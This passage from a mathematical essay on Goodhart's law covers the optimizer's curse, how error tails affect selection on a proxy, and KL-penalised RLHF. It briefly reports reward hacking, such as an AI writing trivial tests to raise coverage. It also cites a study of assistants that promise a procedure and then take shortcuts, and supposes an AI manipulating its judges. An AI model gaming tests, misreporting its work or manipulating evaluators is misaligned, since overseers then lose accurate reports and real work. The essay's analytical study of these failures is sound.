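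The argument still needs an assumption about the starting point. A random mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking an oversized mould gives more nails and better ones. Wentworth therefore assumed that the factory has already made every change that improves one of these qualities without worsening another, a state economists call Pareto optimal. From there, making more nails must worsen their size or strength. (He writes that all the other objectives will suffer, but Pareto optimality guarantees only that at least one will.) The harm may still be delayed, since a factory that puts too much effort into quality and makes too few nails will gain at first from making more.

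A commenter reduced the problem to two numbers, x and y, with x² + y² = 2. The goal is x + y and the proxy is x. If we start at x = 0.5, then y is about 1.32 and the goal is about 1.82. Raising x lifts the goal to 2 at x = y = 1, then lowers it to about 1.41 at x = √2, which is worse than where we started. If we start at x = −1 and y = 1, the goal is 0, and raising x to √2 is a clear gain. Wentworth replied that x must also look like a good proxy beforehand. It does if the options include the inside of the circle, where one can raise x without lowering y.

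### What later papers cite it for

Some recent papers cite the classification without overstating what it shows. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with describing variants of the law, and credits other researchers with conditions and measurements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the mechanisms in the classification "do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful".

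Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, relies more heavily on the classification. Shin studies AI assistants that promise to follow a procedure, such as opening each of fifty files individually, and then take a shortcut. Their training rewards text and ignores behaviour, which Shin calls "a specific instantiation of Goodhart's Law in the sense of Manheim and Garrabrant", namely regressional Goodhart, "formalized by Skalse et al." But the regressional model covers random noise, and the failure to observe behaviour is systematic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work by Skalse and colleagues as concerning proxies whose optimisation lowers the true reward. Selection under independent normal noise never lowers it. Shin has a separate theorem for the claim that the gap between what the assistants promise and what they do is inevitable,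 and the regressional label adds no support to that claim.

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as "fundamentally rooted in Goodhart's Law". This treats a saying as a cause. They call their own explanation a hypothesis, but in their list of contributions they describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

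*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) keeps the names of the classes but changes what they mean. In 2018, "extremal" meant only that the old relationship no longer held. In the 2026 paper, it means that beyond a threshold, more optimisation makes outcomes "actively worse", which makes harm part of the definition. The paper also puts much the same behaviour in two classes. Its extremal example is an AI system that writes trivial tests to raise test coverage, and its causal example is one that writes passing tests without the development work that normally goes with them.

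## Picking the best-scoring option when scores contain error

In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional class, the score is a noisy measure of the goal, and nobody reacts to it. Their equation left out the joint distribution of goal and error, but other researchers have proved theorems about this case. The most general of these theorems requires only weak assumptions.

Suppose the fund head scores n papers and funds the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling when the options are outputs of an AI system, and OpenAI describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy.

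### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, asked what a decision maker should expect if she ranks options by their estimated value and takes the top one. (They seem to have coined the term, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog whose author published a similar analysis a year after them.)

Let the options have true values G₁, …, Gₙ and scores M₁, …, Mₙ. Smith and Winkler assume that each score is unbiased, so that if she could score the same option again and again, the scores would average out to its true value:

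E[Mᵢ | G₁, …, Gₙ] = Gᵢ

Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

M_w − G_w ≥ M_w − G_b ≥ M_b − G_b

The first inequality holds because G_b is at least as large as G_w, and the second because M_w is at least as large as M_b. Now average over the errors. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the scores, so the right-hand side averages to zero, and therefore

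E[M_w − G_w] ≥ 0

On average, the highest-scoring option is worth no more than its score. Smith and Winkler call the average gap the expected disappointment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through the proof, adds that this gap is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

Since M_b − G_b averages to zero, we can also split the gap into two parts:

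E[M_w − G_w] = E[M_w − M_b] + E[G_b − G_w]

The chooser's disappointment is the sum of two amounts. The first is how far the top-scoring option outscores the option with the highest true value, and the second is the value she loses by not choosing that option. Neither amount can be negative, so the value she loses is never more than her disappointment.

The proof requires the errors to average zero for each option, but they don't have to be normally distributed, independent of each other, or equally large for every option. The errors in citation counts may not average zero. If citation counts always overrate papers on fashionable topics, for example, they are biased and the theorem doesn't cover them. If every score were ten points too low, the chosen option would usually turn out better than its score.

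### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all worth exactly zero, whose scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. If F(v) is the chance that any one score is below v, the chance that the winner's score is below v is F(v)³, because all three scores must be below v. The winner's score averages about 0.85. The average is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, figures that Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces from Smith and Winkler. The choice does no damage here, because every option is worth zero.

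The gap shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a fault in their simulation made the disappointment look much too small. After a reader noticed, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Gap Δ between options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
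|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still give the uncorrected numbers, so anyone who wants to use them should check which version they have.

Errors matter less when the options share them. Take two equally good options, each of which scores one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three-quarters of the time, and the winner's score averages half a point above its value. If both errors always go the same way, the winner is overrated as often as it is underrated, so the expected disappointment is zero. For the fund head, an error that inflates all citation counts equally would be harmless in this way.

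### When goal and error are both normal

The optimizer's curse doesn't tell her how good the winner is. For that we need to know how the goal varies across options. Let G be normal with mean μ, let ξ be normal with mean 0, and let the two be independent. Define

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

and look at what is left of G after subtracting k times the score's distance from the mean, that is, at R = G − μ − k(M − μ). Its covariance with M is

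Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 0

For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence. R therefore averages zero whatever the score is, which gives

E[G | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ)

The expected value of the goal lies a fixed fraction k of the way from the mean to the score. Lucas's producers use the same formula to work out how much of a price rise to believe. If quality has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the errors also have standard deviation 10, a paper that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65. If the standard deviation of the errors is halved, the expected quality is 74. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also applies to scores below the mean, so a paper that scores 20 is probably better than its score suggests.

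If μ = 0 and both variances are 1, then k = 1/2 and scores have variance 2. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The top-scoring paper's expected quality is half that.

| Papers scored | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if she could see quality directly |
|---|---|---|---|
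| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

(The top 1% of a large population averages 1.88, which is slightly more than 1.77, because the best of a random hundred sometimes falls outside the population's top 1%.)

Her disappointment grows from 1.77 to 2.72 as she goes from 100 papers to 10,000, but the quality of what she funds grows too. The expected quality in each row is about 71% of what she would get by seeing quality directly, and 0.71 is the correlation between M and G before selection. In the normal case, selecting on the proxy gives her a share of the achievable gain equal to this correlation, however hard she selects. Even a very noisy score helps. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, the top-scoring paper out of 100 has an average score of about 7.93 and an average quality of 0.79, while the top-scoring paper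 out of 10,000 has an average score of about 12.18 and an average quality of 1.22.

Each further gain takes more reading, and reading a hundred times as many papers improves the winner by only about half. But the winner's quality can keep rising without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, describes the proxy in the normal case as "inefficient, but it’s not doomed".

### The regressional Goodhart identity

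Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state a slightly more general version, which later work calls the "Regressional Goodhart Identity". They assume that G and ξ are independent, that each has a probability density, and that G is normal. They also assume that either

- (a) ξ is normal, or
- (b) ξ always lies within some distance δ of its mean.

Then, for any score m,

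E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[ξ]) × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) + ε

In case (a), ε is zero and this is the formula we just derived, except that the error may have a nonzero mean. In case (b), ε becomes negligible compared with Var(ξ) as δ shrinks to zero.

The proof for case (b) uses the fact that, among papers of above-average quality, slightly worse ones are more common than slightly better ones. A paper with a high score is therefore more likely to be a slightly worse paper with a lucky error than a slightly better one with an unlucky error. How much more likely depends on how steeply the density of G falls at m. For a normal G, this gives the same fraction as before, up to an error that vanishes faster than Var(ξ).

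Gao and colleagues inferred that if regressional failure were the only kind present, the true goal would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments on AI systems, the true goal eventually fell, so they concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of failure occurred. The argument is good when the noise is normal, but when the noise is bounded it also requires δ to be small, because the identity describes only what happens as δ shrinks.

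Suppose the quality of papers is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a clerical fault adds almost exactly 3 points to half of the scores, picked at random, and subtracts almost exactly 3 from the rest. These errors are bounded and independent of quality. The top 75% of papers by score have an average quality of 0.27. The top half average only 0.01, because nearly all of them are papers that gained 3 points, and those were picked at random. The top quarter average 0.80. As selection gets stricter, average quality therefore rises, falls almost back to 0, and rises again.

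If G is normal and the error ξ stays within δ of its mean, the expected goal cannot fall as the score rises when δ is no larger than the standard deviation of G. This is because the slope of E[G | M = m] at any score m is 1 − Var(ξ | M = m)/Var(G), and the variance of such an error is at most δ². In the clerical example, δ is three times the standard deviation of G.

The identity implies that, when errors are normal, the goal keeps rising as selection on the score gets stronger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this result to a broad class of independent errors with light enough tails.

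### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to adjust the scores before choosing. The decision maker specifies a prior, which is a distribution for the true values before she sees any scores, and a distribution for the errors. She then replaces each score with the option's expected true value given all the scores, and picks the option with the highest result. When both distributions are normal, she replaces a score m with μ + k(m − μ). Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every score towards the prior mean μ.

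If Ĝᵢ = E[Gᵢ | all scores] and w is now the option with the highest Ĝ, then

E[Ĝ_w − G_w | all scores] = Ĝ_w − Ĝ_w = 0

since the scores determine both w and Ĝ_w. The expected disappointment is exactly zero. The raw scores were unbiased in a different sense, namely on average for a given true value. But the fund head knows the scores when she chooses and doesn't know the true values, so she needs estimates that are right on average for given scores. For the best of 100 papers, she would expect 1.77 instead of 3.55, and on average she would get it.

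Shrinkage makes her forecast accurate, but she would still fund the same paper as before. If all the options have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage applies the same increasing function to every score, so the ranking cannot change.

Shrinking scores toward the prior mean can change their ranking when some are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler, gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One was accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so the accurately labelled box was the better choice. If the prior and the errors are normal, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, a score of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, below the 1.6 for a score of 2 with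 error variance 0.25. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that picking by the shrunken scores never does worse on average than picking by the raw ones. According to the forum post, Smith and Winkler did not address this explicitly.

All of this depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the decision maker is supposed to get it. Suppose the fund head thinks the variance of quality is 9 when it is really 1. She multiplies scores by 0.9 instead of 0.5, expects 3.19 from the best-scoring of 100 options, and gets 1.77, so she is still disappointed by 1.42. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating part of the prior from the scores themselves, which helps when there are many comparable options.

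She doesn't need the prior if she has a second, independent score for each paper. She picks the winner using the first score and forecasts its quality using the second. The second score's error had no influence on the choice, so it still averages zero for the winner. Data scientists do this when they choose between models on one set of data and measure the chosen model's accuracy on another. However, she would choose better if she used both scores to choose.

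### Disappointment without harm

Under Smith and Winkler's assumption, choosing by score can still be worse than choosing at random. Suppose one paper has quality 1 and always scores 1. Another has quality 0 and scores 1.5 with probability 80% and −6 with probability 20%, which averages to zero. Both scores are unbiased. The fund head picks the worse paper four times in five and gets an average quality of 0.2, while a coin toss would have given her 0.5. This net harm happens because the size of the error depends on which paper she is scoring.

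It cannot happen if the error is independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets the proof as an exercise, and it is short. A paper of quality g clears a threshold m if its error exceeds m − g. The better the paper, the smaller the error it needs, so its chance of clearing the threshold is at least as high as that of a worse paper. Selection therefore gives better papers at least as much weight as worse ones, and

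E[G | M > m] ≥ E[G]

The same reasoning applies to the highest-scoring of n papers drawn from one population. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, although that shape determines whether stricter selection keeps helping.

When goal and error are independent and normally distributed, only the mildest of the four grades of failure occurs, a loss of correlation among the papers she keeps. The goal does not plateau or reverse, and there is no net harm.

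Selection leaves the expected quality at any given score unchanged, so the lost correlation does not support Strathern's wording. If the fund head treated a score of 3.55 as the paper's true quality, she was already overrating the paper before anyone made citations a target.

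## How the tails of the error decide whether further selection helps

With normal errors the goal keeps rising however hard the fund head selects. With other errors it can stop rising or fall back. Suppose she funds every paper whose score exceeds m, and suppose the errors are independent of quality. Write S(x) for the chance that an error exceeds x. A paper of quality g needs an error above m − g, so the average quality of what she funds is

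E[G | M > m] = E[ G · S(m − G) ] / E[ S(m − G) ]

This is an average that weights a paper of quality g by S(m − g). Independence rules out net harm but still allows a reversal.

Whether more selection helps depends on the ratio S(m − 1)/S(m), the weight of a paper of quality 1 relative to that of a paper of quality 0. If the ratio grows as m rises, she keeps getting better at picking good papers. If it settles at a constant above 1, she stops improving, and if it falls back to 1, her choices become nearly random.

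### Three kinds of error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the effect of selection for several distributions. They measure selection pressure by α, the share of options kept, and the relative size of the error by ε, where ε² = Var(ξ)/Var(G). If G and ξ are independent, the correlation between M and G before selection is 1/√(1 + ε²), so a correlation of 0.99 means ε is about 0.14.

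The simplest case is an exponential error, with S(x) = e^(−λx). Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any threshold of 1 or more, a paper of quality g has weight e^(−λm) · e^(λg). The first factor is the same for every paper and cancels, so m drops out and every such threshold gives the same average quality:

E[G | M > m] = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ

If the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1, the top 10% of papers by score have an average quality of 0.90, and so do the top 0.001%. Score and quality have exactly zero correlation among the selected papers because the exponential distribution is memoryless. However large an error a paper needed to reach the threshold, it exceeds the threshold by 0.1 on average. Beyond a finite level of selection, stricter selection therefore doesn't raise average quality at all.

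A normal error falls off faster than this, and S(m − 1)/S(m) grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the goal to be normal as well and show that for small α the correlation among survivors is approximately

1/(ε √(2 ln(1/α)))

(I.e. it goes to zero, but very slowly. Their formula has two smaller terms under the root.)

For a power-law error, S(x) = (η/x)^(β−1) when x is at least η, the smallest possible error. The variance is finite if β exceeds 3. As m grows, the ratio S(m − 1)/S(m) = (m/(m − 1))^(β−1) tends to 1, so a paper of quality 1 becomes hardly more likely to clear the bar than a paper of quality 0, since both need a very large error.

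The correlation also becomes negative along the way. For m ≥ 1 + η, the average score of the surviving papers of quality g is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which is lower for better papers. A bad paper needs a bigger error to survive, and a power-law error that clears a higher bar tends to overshoot it by more. Among the survivors, then, the highest scores tend to go to the worst papers. As α shrinks further the correlation returns to zero from below, like −α^(1/(β−1))/((β − 2)ε). (The published formula has an extra √12 in the denominator, because the paper mishandles the variance of the uniform goal, which is 1/12.)

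The next table compares the three errors. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1 in every column, and the correlation between score and quality starts at 0.99. The power law has β = 4 and η = 0.0475.

| Share of papers kept | Average quality, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
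| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The last column is heading for 0.5, the average of all papers.

### 14% against 2 in 100 billion

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against keeping a share α smaller than about ε when the errors follow a power law. This limit is roughly half of the options at an initial correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, they consider the measure essentially fine as long as α is above exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about 2 in 100 billion at a correlation of 0.99. At that correlation, the two limits differ by a factor of about seven billion, although the errors have the same variance.

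Neither limit marks an exact point of failure. In the power-law column of the table, score and quality are still positively correlated at 14%. The correlation turns negative at about 10%, and average quality keeps rising until about 4%. Someone who followed the rule would stop early and get 0.92 instead of 0.96, a small loss compared with that from continuing to one in a million. In the normal case, the correlation among the top 2 in 100 billion is still about 0.7, and the goal would keep rising with further selection.

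The fund head can't use either rule unless she knows which kind of error she has, and she can't learn that from the initial correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this among their open problems. Estimating how often extreme errors occur takes a great deal of data, and she can't observe any errors without knowing the true quality of some papers.

She could instead try to make the tail lighter. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and they refer readers to robust statistics, which includes methods such as taking the median. Suppose errors have a tail like 1/x³ and a single score is too high by more than 1 with probability 1 in 1,000. The average of three independent scores is too high by more than 1 about once in 9,000 times, usually because of one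 huge error. The median is too high by more than 1 only if at least two of the scores are, which happens about once in 330,000 times, and its tail falls like 1/x⁶. That is still a power law, so the reversal still happens, but later.

### When good outcomes have a heavy tail too

The goal, here a paper's quality, may also have a heavy tail if a few papers are worth thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose the density of the goal falls like g^(−γ) and that of the error like x^(−β). El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal has the heavier tail (γ < β), the correlation between score and quality among the selected papers goes to 1 as selection becomes stricter, because a paper with an extreme score is nearly always extremely good.

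They state that the correlation becomes negative if the error has the heavier tail, but their own constant has the sign they claim only if γ − β is greater than 1. Among papers scoring above m, very roughly a fraction m^(−(γ−β)) have a quality of around m, and the rest are ordinary papers with enormous errors. With a gap of 0.5 and m = 10,000, about 1 paper in 100 is worth about 10,000, which adds about 100 to the average. Nearly everything she funds is then ordinary, but average quality keeps rising with m because of the few excellent papers. With a gap above 1, the fraction of excellent papers shrinks faster than their quality grows, and the average falls back.

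The reversal can also come very late. For β = 3.5, γ = 7 and ε = 1/256, El-Mhamdi and Hoang see it only when they keep about one option in four million, a much stricter selection than the 1 in 256 their rule of thumb would suggest.

### Two general theorems

Kwa and colleagues proved limits for whole classes of distributions instead of calculating them for one family at a time. Both theorems below assume that G and ξ are independent.

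Their Theorem 5 has three further conditions:

- G has a finite mean.
- ξ is subexponential, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. (A large total, in other words, almost always comes from one large error.) Power-law and log-normal errors qualify.
- For some p > 1, t^p · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) tends to zero, so the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

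Then E[G | M ≥ t] tends to E[G]. For two power laws, the third condition requires γ − β to exceed 1, which is the boundary we just found.

The proof divides the possible values of G into four ranges, using a cut-off h(t) that grows slowly with t. When G is between −h(t) and h(t), the error has to be close to t, and its tail is so flat there that conditioning hardly changes the distribution of G. Values of G below −h(t) are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. When G is between h(t) and t − h(t), both G and the error must be fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error. When G is above t − h(t), it can clear the threshold with little or no error, but the third condition makes such values so rare that they add nothing to the average in the limit.

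Theorem 6 gives the opposite result. If S(t + 1)/S(t) tends to zero, and G has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[G | M > t] tends to infinity, even if G is heavy-tailed. The proof uses an arbitrary level c. A paper with quality below c survives with probability at most S(t − c), and one with quality above c + 1 survives with probability at least S(t − c − 1). The ratio of the first bound to the second tends to zero as t grows, so survivors above c + 1 eventually outnumber those below c by any given factor. Selection also doesn't lower the average quality of the papers below c, so the overall average is eventually at least c.

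There is a gap between the theorems, and the exponential distribution is in it. Its ratio S(t + 1)/S(t) is always e^(−λ), which doesn't go to zero, and it is not subexponential. The result then depends on the goal. If quality is standard normal and the errors are exponential with mean 1, the average quality of the survivors approaches 1 and stays there, although there is no limit to how good a paper can be. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* opens with the advice that one can go "full speed ahead" if the error is light-tailed. For exponential errors, which count as light-tailed, that is too generous. (The post's own statement of the theorem asks for tails lighter than an exponential.)

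Theorem 5 also settles part of a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. They could not analyse a uniform goal with log-normal errors, but their numerical calculations, which they warned might be unreliable, suggested that the average goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. A uniform goal has no tail and log-normal errors are subexponential, so the average must eventually return to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

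### Errors that depend on the goal

All of this assumes that bad papers are no more prone to large errors than good ones. Without that assumption, the fund head can do worse than a coin toss even with unbiased scores, as in the earlier two-paper example, and the harm can be unbounded.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to the forum post, gives an example in which quality g can be any positive or negative number, with density ½e^(−|g|) and mean zero. The score equals g when g ≥ 0. When g is negative, a coin toss decides whether an error of g² − g is added to g or subtracted from it, and adding it gives a score of g². A paper of quality −10 therefore scores 100 half of the time. Without error, a paper needs a quality above 100 to score above 100, which is so unlikely that we can ignore it. Practically every paper above that threshold has a quality below −10, and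 their average quality is about −11. For a threshold of m, the average is about −(√m + 1), so it falls without limit as the threshold rises.

In this example, the score has a correlation of 0.31 with quality before selection, and the errors grow without limit as quality gets worse. A further exercise in the post is to find such an example in which the error variance never exceeds 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem gives an example in which strong selection on the measure M makes the goal G worse. The error has mean zero and the same variance ε² at every value g of the goal, so the initial correlation can be as close to 1 as we like. −G is exponentially distributed, so the goal is never positive. Only the shape of the error distribution depends on g. Its power-law exponent is 4 + 1/(1 − g), so the tail gets slightly heavier as g decreases. As the threshold m grows, the cases with M ≥ m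 come increasingly from very low values of g, where the tail is heaviest, and E[G | M ≥ m] tends to minus infinity.

But the average falls extremely slowly. By a rough calculation from their formula, it falls about as fast as −√(ln m), so it reaches −10 when the threshold m is around 10⁴³. In the coin-toss example, the average falls to −11 when the fund head keeps the top 1 paper in 88,000. The average falls without bound in both cases, but only the second result would worry anyone who selects from a realistic number of options.

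Light tails don't guarantee that further selection helps when the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal G is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if G is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average goal tends to 0 as selection gets stricter, but it tends to 1, because almost every survivor comes from the range with errors, and those near the top of that range need the smallest error to score highly. The example still supports their point, because the average would rise without limit if every option had the same normal error. Making the best options' scores more accurate has therefore made the outcome worse.

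El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose measure underestimates how much users will get hooked on what it shows them. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available setting achieved 56,539. They call this suggestive, and it is only a simulation with parameters they picked, but the dependence in it arises from a mechanism rather than from a formula designed to make the measure fail.

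### Majka and El-Mhamdi's two cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to study dependence systematically. In their first case, G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. As m grows,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that a is greater than b guarantees that a + c, the covariance of G and M, is positive. In the joint normal case, the sign of this covariance before selection determines the effect of selecting on the measure. Selection raises the goal without limit if the measure and the goal are positively correlated, and lowers it without limit if they are negatively correlated.

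They also report that a positive covariance between goal and error reduces the expected goal. This is true at a fixed threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the expected goal is about 0.71m at c = 0.25 and about m at c = −0.25. But scores are also more spread out when c is positive, so the same threshold discards fewer papers. If the fund head keeps the top 1% in both cases, the result reverses, and the average quality is 2.52 with the positive covariance and 2.31 with the negative one. She needs this second comparison, since she presumably has a fixed budget.

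In their second case, the goal is exponential with mean 1. Given a quality of g, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp( −g( (x/η)^(b−1) − 1 ) )

for x ≥ η, where b is now the exponent of a power law. Papers of very low quality are the ones with a good chance of an enormous error. Averaged over all papers, the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1).

Is M a reasonable proxy here to begin with? The variance is finite only for b > 3, so below that there is no correlation to speak of. Above it,

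Cov(G, M) = 1 − η(b − 1)/((2b − 3)(b − 2))

With b = 4, the initial correlation is 0.65 if η = 1 and 0.997 if η = 0.1. (For η above 10/3 it is negative, and nobody should have used the measure.) So the example covers measures that look excellent. This is what selection does to the average goal when η = 0.1:

| Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 11.9 |
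| 1 in 1.6 million | 8.5 |
| 1 in 8 million | 0.37 |
| 1 in 16 million | 0.006 |

Selection first raises the goal's value almost twelvefold, but the value then falls to nearly zero as selection increases by less than two further orders of magnitude. A test of the measure on a hundred thousand papers would have shown only improvement.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average goal falls like (η/m)^(b−1), and they conclude that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This conclusion is surprising only because they measure selection pressure by the threshold m. The share α of papers scoring above m also falls like (η/m)^(b−1), so when α is small enough, the average goal is about α, whatever b is.

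Their summary table generalises from these two families to all goals and errors with the same kinds of tail. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, with no assumption of independence, the table labels the outcome "strong", meaning that the goal goes to its minimum. But this case includes independent errors, and with a uniform goal and an independent power-law error, the average goal goes to 0.5, although its minimum is 0. When both tails are light, the table labels the outcome "benign", with or without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential error is a counterexample, since the goal stops short of its maximum. The proofs show what can happen in two families, so the table is best read as a list of examples.

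### Four vocabularies

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and the correlation is near zero, and strong when further optimisation is harmful and the correlation is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they use "strong" in the same sense, but their formal definition requires the goal to fall to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" when the goal returns to the average it had before selection. The word is odd for a return to the starting point, though this would be a serious failure if the starting point was already bad.

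| Case | What happens to the goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, normal error | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign | No name |
| Uniform goal, exponential error | Plateau | Weak | Weak | No name |
| Uniform goal, power-law error | Reversal to the initial average | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |
| Exponential goal, dependent heavy-tailed error | Net harm | Not covered | Strong | Not covered |

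In the third row, the same result counts as weak, strong and catastrophic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "weak" in yet another sense, to mean that the highest-scoring options are good but not the best.

### Who was first

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to prove a direct link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error. Their paper is dated October 2024, but the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* appeared on 9 May 2023, and its follow-up, with proofs of what became Theorems 5 and 6, came six days later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't cite either post. They say in a footnote that their paper was held up while one of them worked at Google, where some reviewers objected to a mention of YouTube, so they may well have had the result earlier. The general limits were published first in the forum posts, but the formulas for the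 correlation are El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.

### How much rests on independence

One reviewer of the forum post accepted the mathematics but found it implausible that the error is independent of the true value. People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and the worry is that it will fail in unusual ones. For example, a smile is good evidence of a happy person, but not in a world filled with smiling dummies. Similarly, if an AI system writes a research proposal clever enough to manipulate its judges, their error is nothing like random noise. One of the post's authors agreed that independence was probably its biggest weakness, but defended writing a proxy as goal plus error. According to the post, ambitious plans are likely to vary more in their true value and also be harder to judge, which would already break independence.

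This objection limits where the theorems apply. The fund head can use them if citation errors are mostly luck. If the errors come from authors who have learned to attract citations, she needs to know which authors do it, and she can't learn that from a theorem about tails.

The follow-up post opened a prediction market on whether anyone would strengthen its results or prove something about the dependent case. Majka and El-Mhamdi have arguably proved something about the dependent case for two families, but a theorem for a broad class of dependent errors would be much more valuable.

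In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems, and that developers therefore need to limit optimisation. They reason that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely when the goal is as complicated as human preferences. But the error doesn't need a thinner tail. If the goal and the error are independent and normal, and the error has nine times the variance, its tail is much thicker than the goal's, yet the goal still rises without limit as selection increases. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results they rely on hold only for specific families of distributions. They also say, correctly, that nobody knows the tail of the error for a general-purpose AI system. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make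 the worst case likely.

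## Penalties for moving away from a starting policy, and the curves fitted in experiments

Someone who doesn't know the tail of the error can still limit how far she optimises. Engineers who train chatbots do this with a penalty. They start from a language model that already writes reasonable answers, which is the base policy π₀. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Its score is the proxy M. They then look for a policy π that maximises

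E_π[M] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Wang and colleagues give this as the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The engineers hope that the reward model is accurate for answers like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the new answers close to those.

### What the penalty does

If π can be any distribution over the options, the best policy has an exact form:

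π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) · e^(M(x)/β)

If one option scores β points more than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e. A small β therefore means strong optimisation.

Recall the fund head's 999 honest papers, whose scores equal their quality, and the one fraud with quality 0 and a score of 110. Her base policy is to draw one of the 1,000 by lot. This is what she gets as she relaxes the penalty:

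| β | KL | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 81 | 80 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 91 | 88 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 93 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 97 | 83 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 109 | 12 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 110 | 0 |

With a β of around 8, the penalty works very well. With a β of 2, she does far worse than a random draw, even though the correlation started at 0.99. The penalty limits how far she moves from the starting policy, but someone still has to choose β. The average score can't show that β is too low, because it keeps rising throughout the table as β falls.

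The quality column follows a simple rule. Write λ = 1/β, so that λ measures the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average goal gives

d E_π[G] / dλ = Cov_π(G, M)

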